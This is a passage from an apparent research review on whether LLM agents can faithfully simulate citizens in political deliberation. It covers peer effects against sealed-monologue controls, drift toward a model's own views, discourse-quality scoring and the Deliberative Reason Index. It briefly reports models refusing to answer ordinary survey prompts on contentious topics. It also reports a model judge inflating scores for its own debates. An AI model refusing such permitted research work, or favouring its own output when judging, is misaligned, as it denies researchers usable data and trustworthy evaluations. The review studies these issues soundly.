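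The starting beliefs were also a problem. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and models that reason before they answer tended to disagree with the statements more than people did, possibly because they were better at identifying the false ones. A twin that rejects a false claim from the start can't reproduce the change in a person who first believed it and later came to doubt it.

### Motivated reasoning

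People often evaluate political information in ways that let them keep the conclusion they want, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Experimenters can strengthen this tendency, for instance by telling participants they will have to justify their party affiliation, or weaken it by asking them to be even-handed. The agents in a simulation meant to predict how partisans respond to a briefing should react to such cues roughly as people do.

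Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, reran four American experiments from 2013 to 2016 on ten models, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original experiments gave their 8,558 participants different cues and arguments about topics such as an energy law, fracking, oil drilling and tax cuts. For each study, the researchers checked whether the conditions that raised or lowered support among people did the same for a model, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The highest correlation for any model in any study was 0.53, and most were below 0.35. In the study on party polarisation, no model matched the direction of the change in more than 54% of the conditions.

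Many models also refused to answer. Only three of the ten gave enough answers in all four studies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not give enough in any of them. Refusals often depended on the information in the prompt. If an agent gives its opinion before a contentious briefing but refuses to give one afterwards, any change in its opinion can't be measured.

Most of these tests used no persona, which limits what they show about simulated citizens. A model that has not been given a party can hardly be expected to react like a partisan when told to justify its party affiliation. Wali and Tayyab cite the study as evidence that the failure is not due only to instruction-tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. But Pate and colleagues use "base" to mean models without a persona, and the ones they tested, such as GPT-4o mini, had been instruction-tuned. They also gave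 demographic personas to some of the models for one of the four studies, and the models still did not respond as people had.

Dash, Reymond and colleagues assigned models eight different personas and reached a more favourable conclusion in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*. The two findings are compatible, because a persona may lean towards conclusions that suit its identity, as many people do, without leaning further when an experimenter reminds it of its party. Predicting the effect of a particular briefing or discussion depends on how the persona responds to interventions like that reminder, because the prediction is about how far an opinion will move from its starting point.

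## Whether the discussion itself causes the change

A simulated group may change its opinion during a discussion because its members heard each other's arguments. It may also change because each agent kept talking, or because somebody asked the same question again and got a different answer. To separate these causes, a researcher has to run the same agents under different conditions. The peer effect is then a difference between two runs:

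peer effect = final opinion after live discussion − final opinion after sealed monologue.

Suppose six agents split three to three over a cycle lane, and after a live discussion five are in favour. The same six then start again from the same opinions and speak for the same number of rounds, but each sees only its own earlier turns. This time four end in favour, so the peer effect is one agent. If the monologues had also ended with five in favour, the peer effect would be zero, even if the agents in the live discussion had often thanked each other for their insights.

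### The same rooms with and without peers

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* makes this comparison. Jang and colleagues ran 20 rooms for each of seven policy questions. Each room had six personas, three from each side of the question based on their answers in the earlier survey. Each persona spoke once per round for three rounds and answered the survey again in private after each round. An eighth question, on flexible work, had too few personas on one side.

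Between 35% and 50% of the agents in the live debates changed sides. This is close to the most that a one-sided shift could produce, because in a room that starts three to three, half of the agents have changed sides once everyone on the losing side has crossed over. On six of the seven questions, the even split did turn into a clear majority. But the sealed monologues produced almost the same majorities. The table shows how many of GPT-6-sol's six agents supported the first-named option at the end, on average:

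| Question | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environment or economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Penalties or voluntary action | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Climate adaptation or energy transition | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable energy or recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Childcare support or a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits or cash payments for families | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Looser loan limits or reserved housing | 5.70 | 5.55 |

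In five of the six models, debate and monologue differed on average by less than half an agent, even allowing for statistical uncertainty. For the sixth, Qwen-3.8-flash, the difference could have been as large as 0.68 of an agent.

Unstable answers can't explain these majorities. In another control, the agents answered the survey three more times without speaking. This changed 16% of the answers (5% to 30%, depending on the model), but the changes went in both directions and left the rooms close to evenly split. So the agents had to speak for a majority to form, but they didn't need to hear anyone else.

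The averages hide some peer influence. If debate adds one supporter in one room and removes one in another, the average effect is zero even though peers affected both outcomes. Jang and colleagues therefore measured the gap between each debate's final result and its monologue's, then subtracted the gap between two runs of the same monologue. The difference was 0.32 agents per room for GPT-6-sol and ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 across the models.

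On the question about penalties, it was 1.2 agents. This was the only question on which GPT-6-sol's personas were fairly evenly divided in the original survey, and peer influence was largest on this question in four of the six models. Pooling it with questions on which most personas agreed may understate peer influence on divisive issues, where people are most likely to want a deliberation.

The experiment also can't rule out that the agents influenced each other in the live debates. It shows only that they would have reached much the same majorities without their peers. The monologue also exposes an agent to more of its own words, which make up about a sixth of the transcript in a debate but all of it in a monologue. If agents are easily swayed by what they have already said, the monologue strengthens that influence while removing the influence of peers.

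### How agents treat their own words

Agents do seem to be swayed in this way. Jang and colleagues reran the debates after adding a line to the first speaking prompt that told each agent which side it had chosen in the survey. The line reduced the share of GPT-6-sol's agents that changed sides from 48% to 0%. In the other five models, the share fell from 40–49% to 1–15%. Having each agent argue for its side in an opening statement worked about as well.

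The effect depends on the agent's own turns in the transcript. An agent told that it supports the first option argues for that option, then reads its own argument when it answers the private survey. In a separate run, no GPT-6-sol agent switched sides after arguing for its assigned side. When each agent's own turns were hidden from the survey prompt, 47% of the agents ended on the other side. Hiding the turns of another agent on the same side made no difference.

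Jang and colleagues don't claim to know why. The agents may be trying to stay consistent, they may persuade themselves by producing reasons, or they may read the extra line as an instruction. Some of this could be realistic, since people who have defended a position in front of others may also be reluctant to drop it. But a designer can get half of the simulated citizens to change their minds by removing a line that seems to be there only for clarity, or hardly any by adding it. So if a simulation matches the human rate of opinion change, it matters whether the designer settled the wording before seeing the result.

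In a further test, agents modelled on the Shin-Kori respondents read one argument against their current position. The argument was the same each time, but the prompt attributed it to a different source. These are the percentages that moved to the side it argued for:

| | The agent's own last turn | No source | An expert | Another participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 93 | 75 | 34 | 18 |
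| GPT-6-luna | 92 | 91 | 76 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91 | 43 | 42 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 83 | 37 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 81 | 36 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 85 | 42 | 16 | 11 |

In every model, fewer agents changed their views when an argument came from another participant than when the same argument had no source. This is a problem for a simulation of deliberation, in which people are supposed to learn from each other.

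The figures of 81% to 93% for the agent's own words are weak evidence of persuasion, because that label falsely tells the agent that it has already argued for the other side. An agent that then reports the other side may only be trying to stay consistent. The figures for another participant's words may be too high, because the researchers took each agent's starting position from a separate run, and some answers change between runs for no reason. On the policy questions, asking again changed 5% to 30% of answers, a range that includes the last column's figure for every model except GPT-6-luna. Running the test with no argument would show how much of the movement was persuasion.

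### Drift towards the model's own view

If peers don't explain most of the movement, something in the model presumably does. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of this in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They wrote 40 Republican and 40 Democratic personas and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They told a third agent only that it was an American, and used its ratings to measure the model's own view. That agent hardly moved during the debates, while the partisans moved towards it. The partisans moved in the same direction when the third agent was absent.

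To test the cause, Taubenfeld and colleagues further trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 answers it had written in the role of a Republican, then repeated the debates with the original personas. The agents' attitudes, including those of the Democrats, shifted in a Republican direction. Since the personas and format were unchanged, the model's altered leaning is the obvious explanation.

That study had no sealed monologue, and its models are now very old. Jang and colleagues adopted its protocol and found a similar pattern in 2026 models. On six of the seven questions, GPT-6-sol's rooms ended in nearly the same place whether they started unanimous for either option or evenly split. The oddest result was in GPT-6-luna's rooms where all six agents started out preferring a better curriculum to more childcare support, and all six ended up preferring childcare support.

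The end point of a discussion is not always what the model says when it has no persona, so a researcher cannot reliably find it by asking the model. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol always ranked renewable energy above recycling technology, but only 12% of its personas did, and its balanced debates ended with 1.5 supporters out of six. With GPT-4.1-mini, housing discussions ended with about four agents in favour of looser loan limits, although the model without a persona never chose them and fewer than a quarter of its personas did. Arguing itself seems to move agents towards certain positions, perhaps because those positions are easier to argue for.

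Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the two influences together. They had pairs of agents discuss 12 topics for five rounds and modelled each agent's change of opinion. Leaving out the smaller terms and the fading of each effect over time, their equation is

Δxᵢ = α(xⱼ − xᵢ) + β(b − xᵢ),

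where xᵢ is the agent's opinion on a scale from −2 to 2, xⱼ is its partner's opinion and b is the point towards which the model pulls agents on that topic. The size of α measures the influence of the partner, and β that of the model's bias.

A debate between opponents may not be enough to separate the model's bias from the partner's influence. If the agents start at −2 and 2 and b is 0, both effects move them towards the middle. But if both agents start at 2, they already agree, so a move towards 0 has to come from the bias. Brockers and colleagues ran every combination of starting opinions. When they considered each influence alone, the model's bias explained the most movement in all six models they tested. The partner's influence was relatively larger in the two more capable models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. But agents based on those two also changed their opinions least, so the relative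 difference is not evidence that their partners moved them more.

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) seems to contradict all this. It reports that agents' average susceptibility to their peers was between 0.82 and 0.98, where 1 means an agent gives no weight to its initial belief. The figures come from fitting the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which a person's new opinion mixes the group's current opinions with the person's first one. In its standard form, that model has no term corresponding to b, so if all the agents abandon their first opinions and drift to the same point, the fit will count the drift as the group's influence.

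An experiment that varies the peers gives better evidence of influence. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), agents that first answered "yes" to an opinion question changed their answer at least half the time once about 80% of their peers disagreed. For agents that started with "no", the threshold was 62%. An agent in one of Jang and colleagues' balanced rooms has three opponents among its five peers, or 60%, which is below both thresholds. Peers might therefore have little influence in an evenly split room but a lot of influence on a lone dissenter. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways, but it would be easy to test by running a debate and a monologue for rooms split five to one.

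### Comparison with recorded human conversations

None of these experiments shows how much people in the same position would have influenced each other. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected data that can help with this. They recruited 2,832 US residents, put them in groups of four and gave each group one of 107 topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. They then removed groups with incomplete or unusable answers, which left 2,788 participants in 697 groups. Participants first rated their agreement privately from 1 to 6. They then met each of the other three members in turn, writing a short public post and chatting for four minutes each time. Afterward, they rated their agreement again. Because each pair met only once, the researchers have a complete record of what everyone read before each message.

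They then built a digital twin of each participant from their demographic details, initial rating, reasons and first post, and had the twins carry on the discussion. Opinions became only slightly more alike in the human groups, where the standard deviation of the private ratings fell by 0.10. It fell by 0.34 in groups of twins based on Llama 3.1 8B.

One participant thought mainstream news organisations did a bad job and still called them very biased in the last round. That person's twin announced a change of mind and went from the strongest disagreement to the strongest agreement.

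The twins also moved towards their first partner's position more strongly than people did, which Chuang and colleagues see as a possible cause of the excessive agreement. This study suggests that agents respond too much to their peers, while another suggests that they would reach much the same positions without them.

Both could be right about what they measured. An agent that starts at 1 can't be above its partner and is probably below the model's default view. If it drifts towards that view, it also gets closer to its partner, which looks like influence. *DEBATE* has no sealed monologue that could separate drift from influence. Running the twins alone would be simple because the data are public, but doing the same with people would require new participants.

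Training on human conversations helped. After Chuang and colleagues trained the Llama model to predict what the participants wrote, the spread of private ratings fell by 0.06 in groups the model had not seen, much closer to the human figure. The training was a small version of what Leike proposed in 2023. Two other small models also improved, but predictions of how opinions changed were still often wrong. They were worse when the twins responded to each other's messages than to real ones, so the errors build up as a simulated conversation goes on.

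### People also change their minds alone

A defender of simulation could reply that people can also change their minds without talking to each other, by reading, listening to experts and thinking things over. If this accounts for most of the change in a minipublic, then agents that reach similar views in monologue and in debate might be behaving realistically.

In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied an Australian citizens' jury on the future of a contested road through rainforest. The jurors' views changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that much of deliberation happens in people's heads, before the group begins to debate.

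Farrar and colleagues (2010) found a more mixed pattern in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, an experiment within a deliberative poll in the New Haven, Connecticut, area. Participants discussed two issues, airport expansion and sharing tax revenue between towns. A random half discussed the airport first and the other half discussed revenue sharing first, so the researchers could compare people who had already discussed an issue with people who had prepared for the same event but not yet discussed it. Discussion changed views about the airport, which was already a prominent local issue, only slightly, but it changed views about revenue sharing much more. The effect of discussion may therefore depend on how much people have thought about the issue beforehand.

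Neither study isolates the effect of peers. The Australian jurors were together during the information phase, and the New Haven sessions included answers from experts as well as conversation among participants. But together the studies make it unreasonable to require that nearly all of the change in a simulation come from peers.

The reply works less well for Jang and colleagues' policy debates. The Australian jurors changed their views while learning about the road, whereas the agents in the monologues received no briefing and heard no experts. Even so, across the models, 39% to 44% of these agents changed sides after reading only their own statements. The human equivalent would be a person who writes down her opinion three times, alone and without new information, and ends up on the other side. Some people would do this, but it would be surprising if two in five did.

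Researchers could test whether the discussion itself changes people's views by using a human monologue control. They would randomly assign people to discuss an issue in a group, write about it alone for the same length of time while rereading their own notes, or answer the survey again. Everyone would receive the same briefing, or none. Suppose 20% of people changed sides after the discussion, 15% after writing and 10% after only being asked again. Peers would then account for five percentage points and writing for another five. A simulation with figures of 45%, 40% and 10% would have the same peer effect but would greatly exaggerate the effect of writing alone, at 30 points instead of five.

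The control would need enough groups to show whether discussion moves some groups one way and others the opposite way, because a simple average would not show this.

### What discussion does to human groups

Researchers disagree even about which way discussion tends to push people. Many social scientists expect group polarisation, in which a group that already leans one way becomes more extreme. If the members' average support is 7 out of 10 before they talk, it might rise to 8. Advocates of deliberative polls expect no such tendency and sometimes find the reverse. At America in One Room, for example, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together.

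Taubenfeld and colleagues used polarisation as their benchmark. They cite a study by Hobolt and colleagues (2023) in which Labour and Conservative supporters in England discussed government policy, and like-minded groups became more polarised. When two simulated Republican personas debated each other, they instead became more moderate, and Taubenfeld and colleagues concluded that the simulation departed from human behaviour.

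Luskin and colleagues (2022) give a reason to be careful about that benchmark. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, they examined 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue from 21 deliberative polls. They found no regular or strong tendency for groups to polarise or for their members' opinions to become more alike. They saw only a faint tendency towards moderation and more similar opinions. The slight convergence in the human groups of *DEBATE* fits this fairly well.

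The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the groups were different. Members of a deliberative poll meet people they disagree with, read balanced materials and have a moderator. The groups that polarised in England were made up of people from one party. A researcher therefore has to compare a simulated group with human groups of the same composition, working under the same rules, because there is no single human pattern that every simulation should reproduce.

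Agents that drift towards the middle anyway could easily pass a comparison with deliberative polls alone. A better test would vary the composition of the group. If like-minded people polarise while mixed groups with a moderator don't, a faithful simulation should show the same contrast. Agents that reach the same position whatever the group's composition would fail this test. The unanimous groups of GPT-6-luna agents that reversed their position would also fail, because neither side of the dispute would predict that reversal.

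### Replacing a participant

Another approach is to put an agent in a human's place and see whether the group's outcome changes. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that an agent doesn't have to copy a person's words to represent them. It has to lead to outcomes that are equally good for the participants. They define the gap as the difference between

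E[payoffs with the real participants] and E[payoffs with the agents],

where a payoff is how much a participant would agree with the outcome and E denotes an average over many runs. In the full definition, this has to hold for the worst case among the decision procedures of interest. An agent may therefore write in a different style, or leave out a remark that would have had no effect, and still count as a perfect representative.

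They tested this with data from an experiment in AI mediation. In each session, three to five people in the UK wrote their opinions on a political question, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. A language model drafted a statement that the group might agree on, each participant wrote a critique of it, and the model revised the statement. The agents replaced the participants only in writing the critiques. Each agent received what its participant had written about the current question, plus that person's opinions and critiques on other questions. The researchers trained models of two sizes on 5,484 contributions from 1,828 people, and tested them on 462 other people and on new questions.

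The revised statements scored lower on predicted agreement when untrained agents replaced either one participant or the whole group. Trained agents caused little or no loss. As in the studies of static fidelity, demographic details helped much less than what people had said about other topics.

Replacing one person was a weak test. A second language model compared the revised statements with the originals and rated the revisions about equally well whichever agent had written the single critique, probably because a critique that differs from the rest tends to have little effect on the mediating model's revision. Differences between the agents were larger when they replaced everyone. One real participant had worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained agent replaced this concern with general approval of the draft, while the larger one kept it. If a group's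 procedure ignores unusual objections, an agent can omit one without changing the outcome, and the agent will still pass the test as a good representative of the person who raised it.

Jarrett and colleagues also used a model to predict how much participants would agree with the new statements, and they acknowledge that human judgments would be better. More importantly for the peer effect, participants in these sessions never saw each other's contributions, so the agents influenced the statement but could not influence another person's thinking or be influenced by it.

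A substitution test for live deliberation would have to allow both. Researchers cannot run the same group twice with fresh minds, so they would need many groups and would decide at random whether a given member or that member's agent took part. They would then compare how the other members' opinions changed. Flamino and colleagues' mixed debates show that people and agents can take part in one discussion. The members eligible for replacement would have to include talkative and persuasive ones, because replacing someone who says almost nothing would make little difference even if the agent were a poor copy. Some groups would also need several agents, since agents that do well among people may still drift when most of the messages they receive come from other agents.

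## Whether the reasoning matches and not only the talk

The members of a simulated group may connect their reasons to their conclusions in a way that people don't, even if the group discusses a road politely, backs up its claims and ends with the same vote as a human group. A transcript is a poor guide to how they reason, because a fluent speaker can find a reason for almost any position.

Researchers score discourse quality from what participants say, and they calculate the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) from participants' answers to private surveys. Groups of agents come close to people on discourse quality. They seem to fall short on the DRI, although the evidence for this shortfall is weaker than the published averages suggest.

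### Scoring the talk

Political scientists introduced the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) in 2003 to study parliamentary debates. Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009) instruct coders to score each speech separately in seven categories and to justify every decision. The categories cover whether the speaker can take part freely, how fully they justify what they want, whether they appeal to the common good or to a group's interests, how much respect they show for other groups, demands and counterarguments, and whether they try to build agreement. For example, "Close the road, because traffic washes soil onto the reef" gives a complete reason, so it scores higher for justification than "Close the road", which gives none.

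The DQI is awkward to use for comparing agents with people. According to *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026), it has no standard way to combine its categories into one score, and it leaves out off-topic talk and clarifying questions, which are common when people meet and probably rarer among agents. Bächtiger and Lindell add that researchers have never settled which scores count as high or low. A claim that agents talk well therefore depends on which human discussion they are compared with.

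Coding by hand is also slow. Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *AQuA*, automated the scoring of online comments. They used a collection of about 13,000 German Facebook comments, already rated by trained coders, to train 20 small add-ons to a language model, called adapters. Each adapter gives a comment 0 to 3 for one feature, such as justification, sarcasm or a proposed solution. AQuA multiplies each rating s by a weight w and adds up the results,

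score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₂₀s₂₀,

then rescales the total to run from 0 to 5. To set the weights, Behrendt and colleagues took 1,742 comments that members of the public had judged as enriching the discussion or not, and calculated how strongly each feature correlated with that verdict.

On AQuA's final scale, a clear proposal for a solution adds 0.89 points and a clear justification adds 0.65. A clear expression of respect adds only 0.02, and engaging with the arguments in another comment subtracts 0.06. A score that gives almost no credit for respect, and none for responding to others' arguments, measures something rather different from the DQI, although Flechtner treats AQuA as an automated version of it. Some of the weights also rest on very little data. The third largest is for remarks about other users' personal characteristics, which appeared in only one of the 178 comments coded for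 that feature. The adapters' accuracy averaged 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but was only 0.37 for relevance.

Behrendt and colleagues tried AQuA on Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll. The three lowest-scoring contributions were all questions, and in one of them a participant admitted to not knowing what the group was discussing, which is useful to say at a real meeting. Agents that are never confused will avoid such low scores, but a faithful simulation of a confusing meeting would include some low-scoring contributions like these.

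An overall score can also hide which kinds of talk are missing. In *Towards Deliberating Agents*, an early test from 2024, GPT-4o scored 9.41 out of 10 for justified reasoning but 2.43 for storytelling. People often explain their politics through personal experience, so a simulated group that argues well but tells few stories may not sound much like a citizens' assembly.

### Good scores without an exchange

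Discourse scores reveal little about whether participants influence one another. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged debates among GPT-6-sol's agents on three indicators adapted from the DQI. They also judged sealed monologues by the same agents, and debates in which a reminder of its starting position had kept every agent on its side. The average scores were:

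| | Justification (0–3) | Common good (0–2) | Respect (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 debates | 1.95 | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| Monologues by the same agents | 2.15 | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| Ten debates in which 47% of agents changed sides | 1.94 | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| Ten debates in which no agent did | 1.99 | 1.27 | 1.93 |

The agents that never changed sides scored far higher on respect, perhaps because they still had opponents whose arguments they could acknowledge. They were also more likely to give reasons for both sides (85% did, compared with 61% in the rooms where agents changed sides). A designer who chose between these set-ups by discourse scores would probably pick the one where discussion changed nobody's mind.

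Jang and colleagues added a measure of reciprocity, which is whether a turn responds to a specific earlier point. In the 35 debates, reciprocity rose from 0.70 out of 1 in the first round to 0.94 in the third. This rise doesn't by itself show a real exchange, because an agent can answer another's point without reconsidering its own position. Reciprocity was higher in the debates where nobody changed sides (0.94) than in those where many did (0.85).

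### How far to trust a model as judge

Many of these scores come from language models, which can rate thousands of turns cheaply. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), a study of human group chats, had Gemma 4 score each message in three runs and averaged the results. Averaging reduces random differences between runs, but it can't remove a bias that appears in every run.

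One such bias is towards a model's own writing. GPT-6-sol gave its own debates 2.75 out of 3 for justification, while the two judges from other companies gave them 1.95. Jang and colleagues therefore left GPT-6-sol's scores out of their main results.

They also had two of the study's authors score 105 turns by hand, without seeing the judges' scores. The table gives the agreement between raters as weighted kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely:

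| | The two model judges | The two human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Common good | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Respect | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Reciprocity | 0.80 | 0.28 |

The models agreed with each other more than the people did, but this doesn't make them more accurate. Flechtner cites research on a "shared illusion", in which model judges agree because they respond to the same surface features and miss the substance. The human ratings weren't a firm standard either, because one person's justification scores averaged 1.36 and the other's 2.39. That gap is about five times as large as the gap between monologues and debates.

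Trained coders agreed much more closely on the Facebook comments behind AQuA, averaging 0.83 on a similar measure. Training is one likely reason. Another may be that Facebook comments range from insults to careful arguments, while simulated turns are nearly all competent in much the same way, so raters have only fine distinctions to make.

Absolute scores are therefore shaky, but comparisons between scores from the same judge are more dependable. Each of the two model judges scored the monologues at least as high as the debates. All four judges, two models and two people, scored justification lower in the third round than in the first.

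A researcher could also train a judge on human ratings. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that general-purpose models agreed only weakly with people about the quality of summaries of public deliberations, and that a small model trained on ratings from 4,500 people did better. The same may not hold for transcripts, but the approach would be easy to try. A researcher could also change the rubric. The criteria in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) included whether a statement was new and whether it was likely to improve the discussion that followed, and the researchers used human annotators to check GPT-4's ratings.

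### The Deliberative Reason Index

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) measures reasoning without scoring the discussion. One of its cases is the Australian citizens' jury on a rainforest road that Goodin and Niemeyer studied. Before and after deliberating, each juror rated a set of considerations, which are statements about the issue, such as that no development should be allowed in World Heritage areas, or that the road mattered because it gave quick access to the north. Each juror also gave their preferences by ranking five options, from paving the road to closing it and restoring the land.

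If people share an understanding of how reasons bear on a decision, agreement on the first should go with agreement on the second. For every pair of participants, the researcher calculates how strongly their considerations correlate and how strongly their preferences correlate. In the version that Flechtner uses,

DRI = 1 − (2/n) × Σ |c − p|,

where n is the number of pairs, c is a pair's correlation on considerations, p is its correlation on preferences, and the sum runs over all the pairs. Three people form three pairs:

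| Pair | Considerations (c) | Preferences (p) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ana and Carla | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ben and Carla | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.5, so the DRI is 1 − (2/3) × 0.5, or about 0.67. Ben and Carla agree much less than Ana and Ben do, but they are the most consistent pair, because they agree about the options exactly as much as they agree about the considerations. An average gap of 0.5 gives a DRI of 0, and larger gaps make it negative. (Flechtner gives −1 as the minimum, but the formula allows lower scores. Two people with identical considerations and opposite rankings would score −3.)

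The rainforest jury's DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49. At the start, the jurors agreed about much of what mattered but not about what to do, which Niemeyer and colleagues attribute to misleading claims from both sides of the public debate. Across 19 forums, the DRI rose in 16, and the average gain was 0.113. A control group in Uppsala, Sweden, that only answered the surveys did not improve. The gains depended heavily on how a forum prepared its members, and the best results came where members first worked out their own principles for talking to each other.

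The DRI isn't enough on its own, because a group can get a perfect score without having reconciled anything. If five agents give identical answers, both correlations for every pair are 1, the gap between them is zero, and the group scores 1. Flechtner's diversity score detects this because it averages the distances between members' survey answers, so identical agents score 0.

### DelibSim

Flechtner introduced DelibSim, a system for testing groups of agents on both kinds of measure, in *Can LLMs deliberate?* (2026). He took 12 topics from citizens' assemblies whose members had answered DRI surveys. Groups of five agents answered the same survey, discussed the topic for two rounds and answered again. In some runs, the prompt only told them to deliberate. In others, it also asked them to be respectful, give reasons, consider the common good and avoid premature consensus. In the rest, they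 answered the survey twice with no discussion. With 11 model configurations and five repetitions, this came to 1,980 runs. The models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. The main results were:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average AQuA score | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Diversity before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
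| Diversity after discussion | 6.8 | 17.6 |

The agents' DRI and diversity figures come from the runs with the fuller prompt. In the transcripts, the agents acknowledged each other and built elaborate policy proposals together, but they rarely defended incompatible positions.

The AQuA scores are close, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove them equivalent. The human score also comes from Europolis, which dealt with migration and climate change, so people and agents were not discussing the same topics. Flechtner notes that scores varied much less among agents, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13 compared with 0.43 among people. This may only reflect how the scores were calculated. The agents' scores are for sessions of ten turns, while the 910 human scores appear to be for single contributions. Averaging ten independent scores would by itself reduce a standard deviation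 of 0.43 to about 0.14.

The gain in DRI is statistically fragile. A permutation test of whether the prompts made a difference on these 12 topics gave a corrected p-value of 0.015. But when Flechtner resampled the topics to account for the others he might have picked, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.004 to 0.076, which includes zero. The gain was even smaller with the simpler prompt.

How far the agents fall short of people is also uncertain. The interval for the human gain runs from 0.026 to 0.196 and overlaps with the one for agents. A rough calculation that treats the two gains as independent puts the difference at 0.07, give or take 0.09. The gains are also calculated slightly differently. The agents' figure is the improvement over answering the survey twice without discussion, while the human figure is a before-and-after change. The control group in Uppsala suggests that this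 difference in method matters little for people, but it is only one group.

For someone who wants to predict a particular assembly, results on its topic may matter more than the average across topics. The agents' DRI rose most, by about 0.24, on the future of a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, but fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala. In Niemeyer and colleagues' data, both groups that deliberated in Uppsala improved substantially. Flechtner suggests that agents do better on practical local questions than on ethically contested ones. That is plausible, but the results for individual topics were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

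The difference in diversity is much larger than the others, but the experiment's design partly explains it. In the main study, the agents had no personas, and all five usually ran on the same model. Flechtner also set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable answer each time. Five copies of a model given the same survey should therefore answer almost alike. Mixing models from different companies raised the starting diversity only to about 9.5, so the shared model does not fully explain the difference. However, the agents in these mixed groups still had no personas.

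The same point applies to the finding that agents drift apart while people converge. Agents that start out nearly identical have little room to become more alike, so almost any change in their answers will increase the distance between them. They also have less room to improve on the DRI if their similarity gives them a high score at the start. Testing whether agents can reconcile different views requires starting them with different views.

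### Agents with different values

Flechtner did this in a small pilot with three topics, two models and 60 deliberations. For each topic, he sorted the real assembly members into five clusters by how they rated considerations before deliberation. For each cluster, a language model wrote a short description of a viewpoint based on the five considerations on which the cluster differed most from the average. A second model then tried to identify those considerations from the description. Flechtner accepted a description only if the second model got at least three of the five right, including whether the cluster rated them high or low. Every group then included one agent from each cluster.

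Starting diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human average of 18.8, but the DRI did not improve (its change of −0.058 was not distinguishable from zero). Agreement on considerations rose by 0.066, close to the human rise of 0.077 on the same topics. Agreement on preferences did not rise (−0.008), while among people it rose by 0.104.

Flechtner infers that the agents adjusted their considerations to fit their preferences, the reverse of what people do, but the figures don't establish this. If considerations had moved into line with preferences, the gaps between the two correlations would have shrunk and the DRI would have gone up. The pilot suggests instead that the agents came to agree more about the issues without agreeing more about what to do.

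Even that may be due to the prompt, which told each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions". Following that instruction could have kept agents from changing their views. Jang and colleagues found that a single line restating an agent's position prevented most changes of side. The survey after the discussion also showed agents their earlier answers, which could have discouraged changes, but asked them to update those answers, which could have encouraged changes.

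The simulated groups were more divided than the assemblies partly because of how Flechtner filled the seats. On one topic, the clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, and each got one agent, so a lone dissenter had as much weight as 14 people with a common outlook. The descriptions also emphasized what made each cluster unusual. A better test would choose agents in proportion to cluster size, drop the instruction to be consistent, and compare the results with human groups on those three topics instead of the average of all twelve.

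### Placing a model among human deliberators

The DRI can also compare a model directly with people. Flechtner describes a 2025 study in which Kreia Umbelino and Veri gave DRI surveys from 24 deliberations to 54 language models. They compared each model's answers with those the 526 human participants gave after deliberating. A model scores well only if it agrees with each person about as much on preferences as on considerations, so being identical to other copies of itself doesn't help.

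The models averaged 0.18 and the people averaged 0.34, and people did better in 19 of the 24 cases. People consistently outperformed 23 of the models and were about level with the other 31 on average. Newer models and models that reason before answering were not systematically better, so greater general ability may not be enough to close the gap.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the people had received information and discussed it, while the models answered without a transcript or special training. Flechtner therefore calls the result a baseline rather than a ceiling. Giving the models the participants' materials would show how much of the gap comes from missing information. Comparing the models with people surveyed before deliberation would show whether they resemble ordinary citizens who have not yet thought much about the issue.

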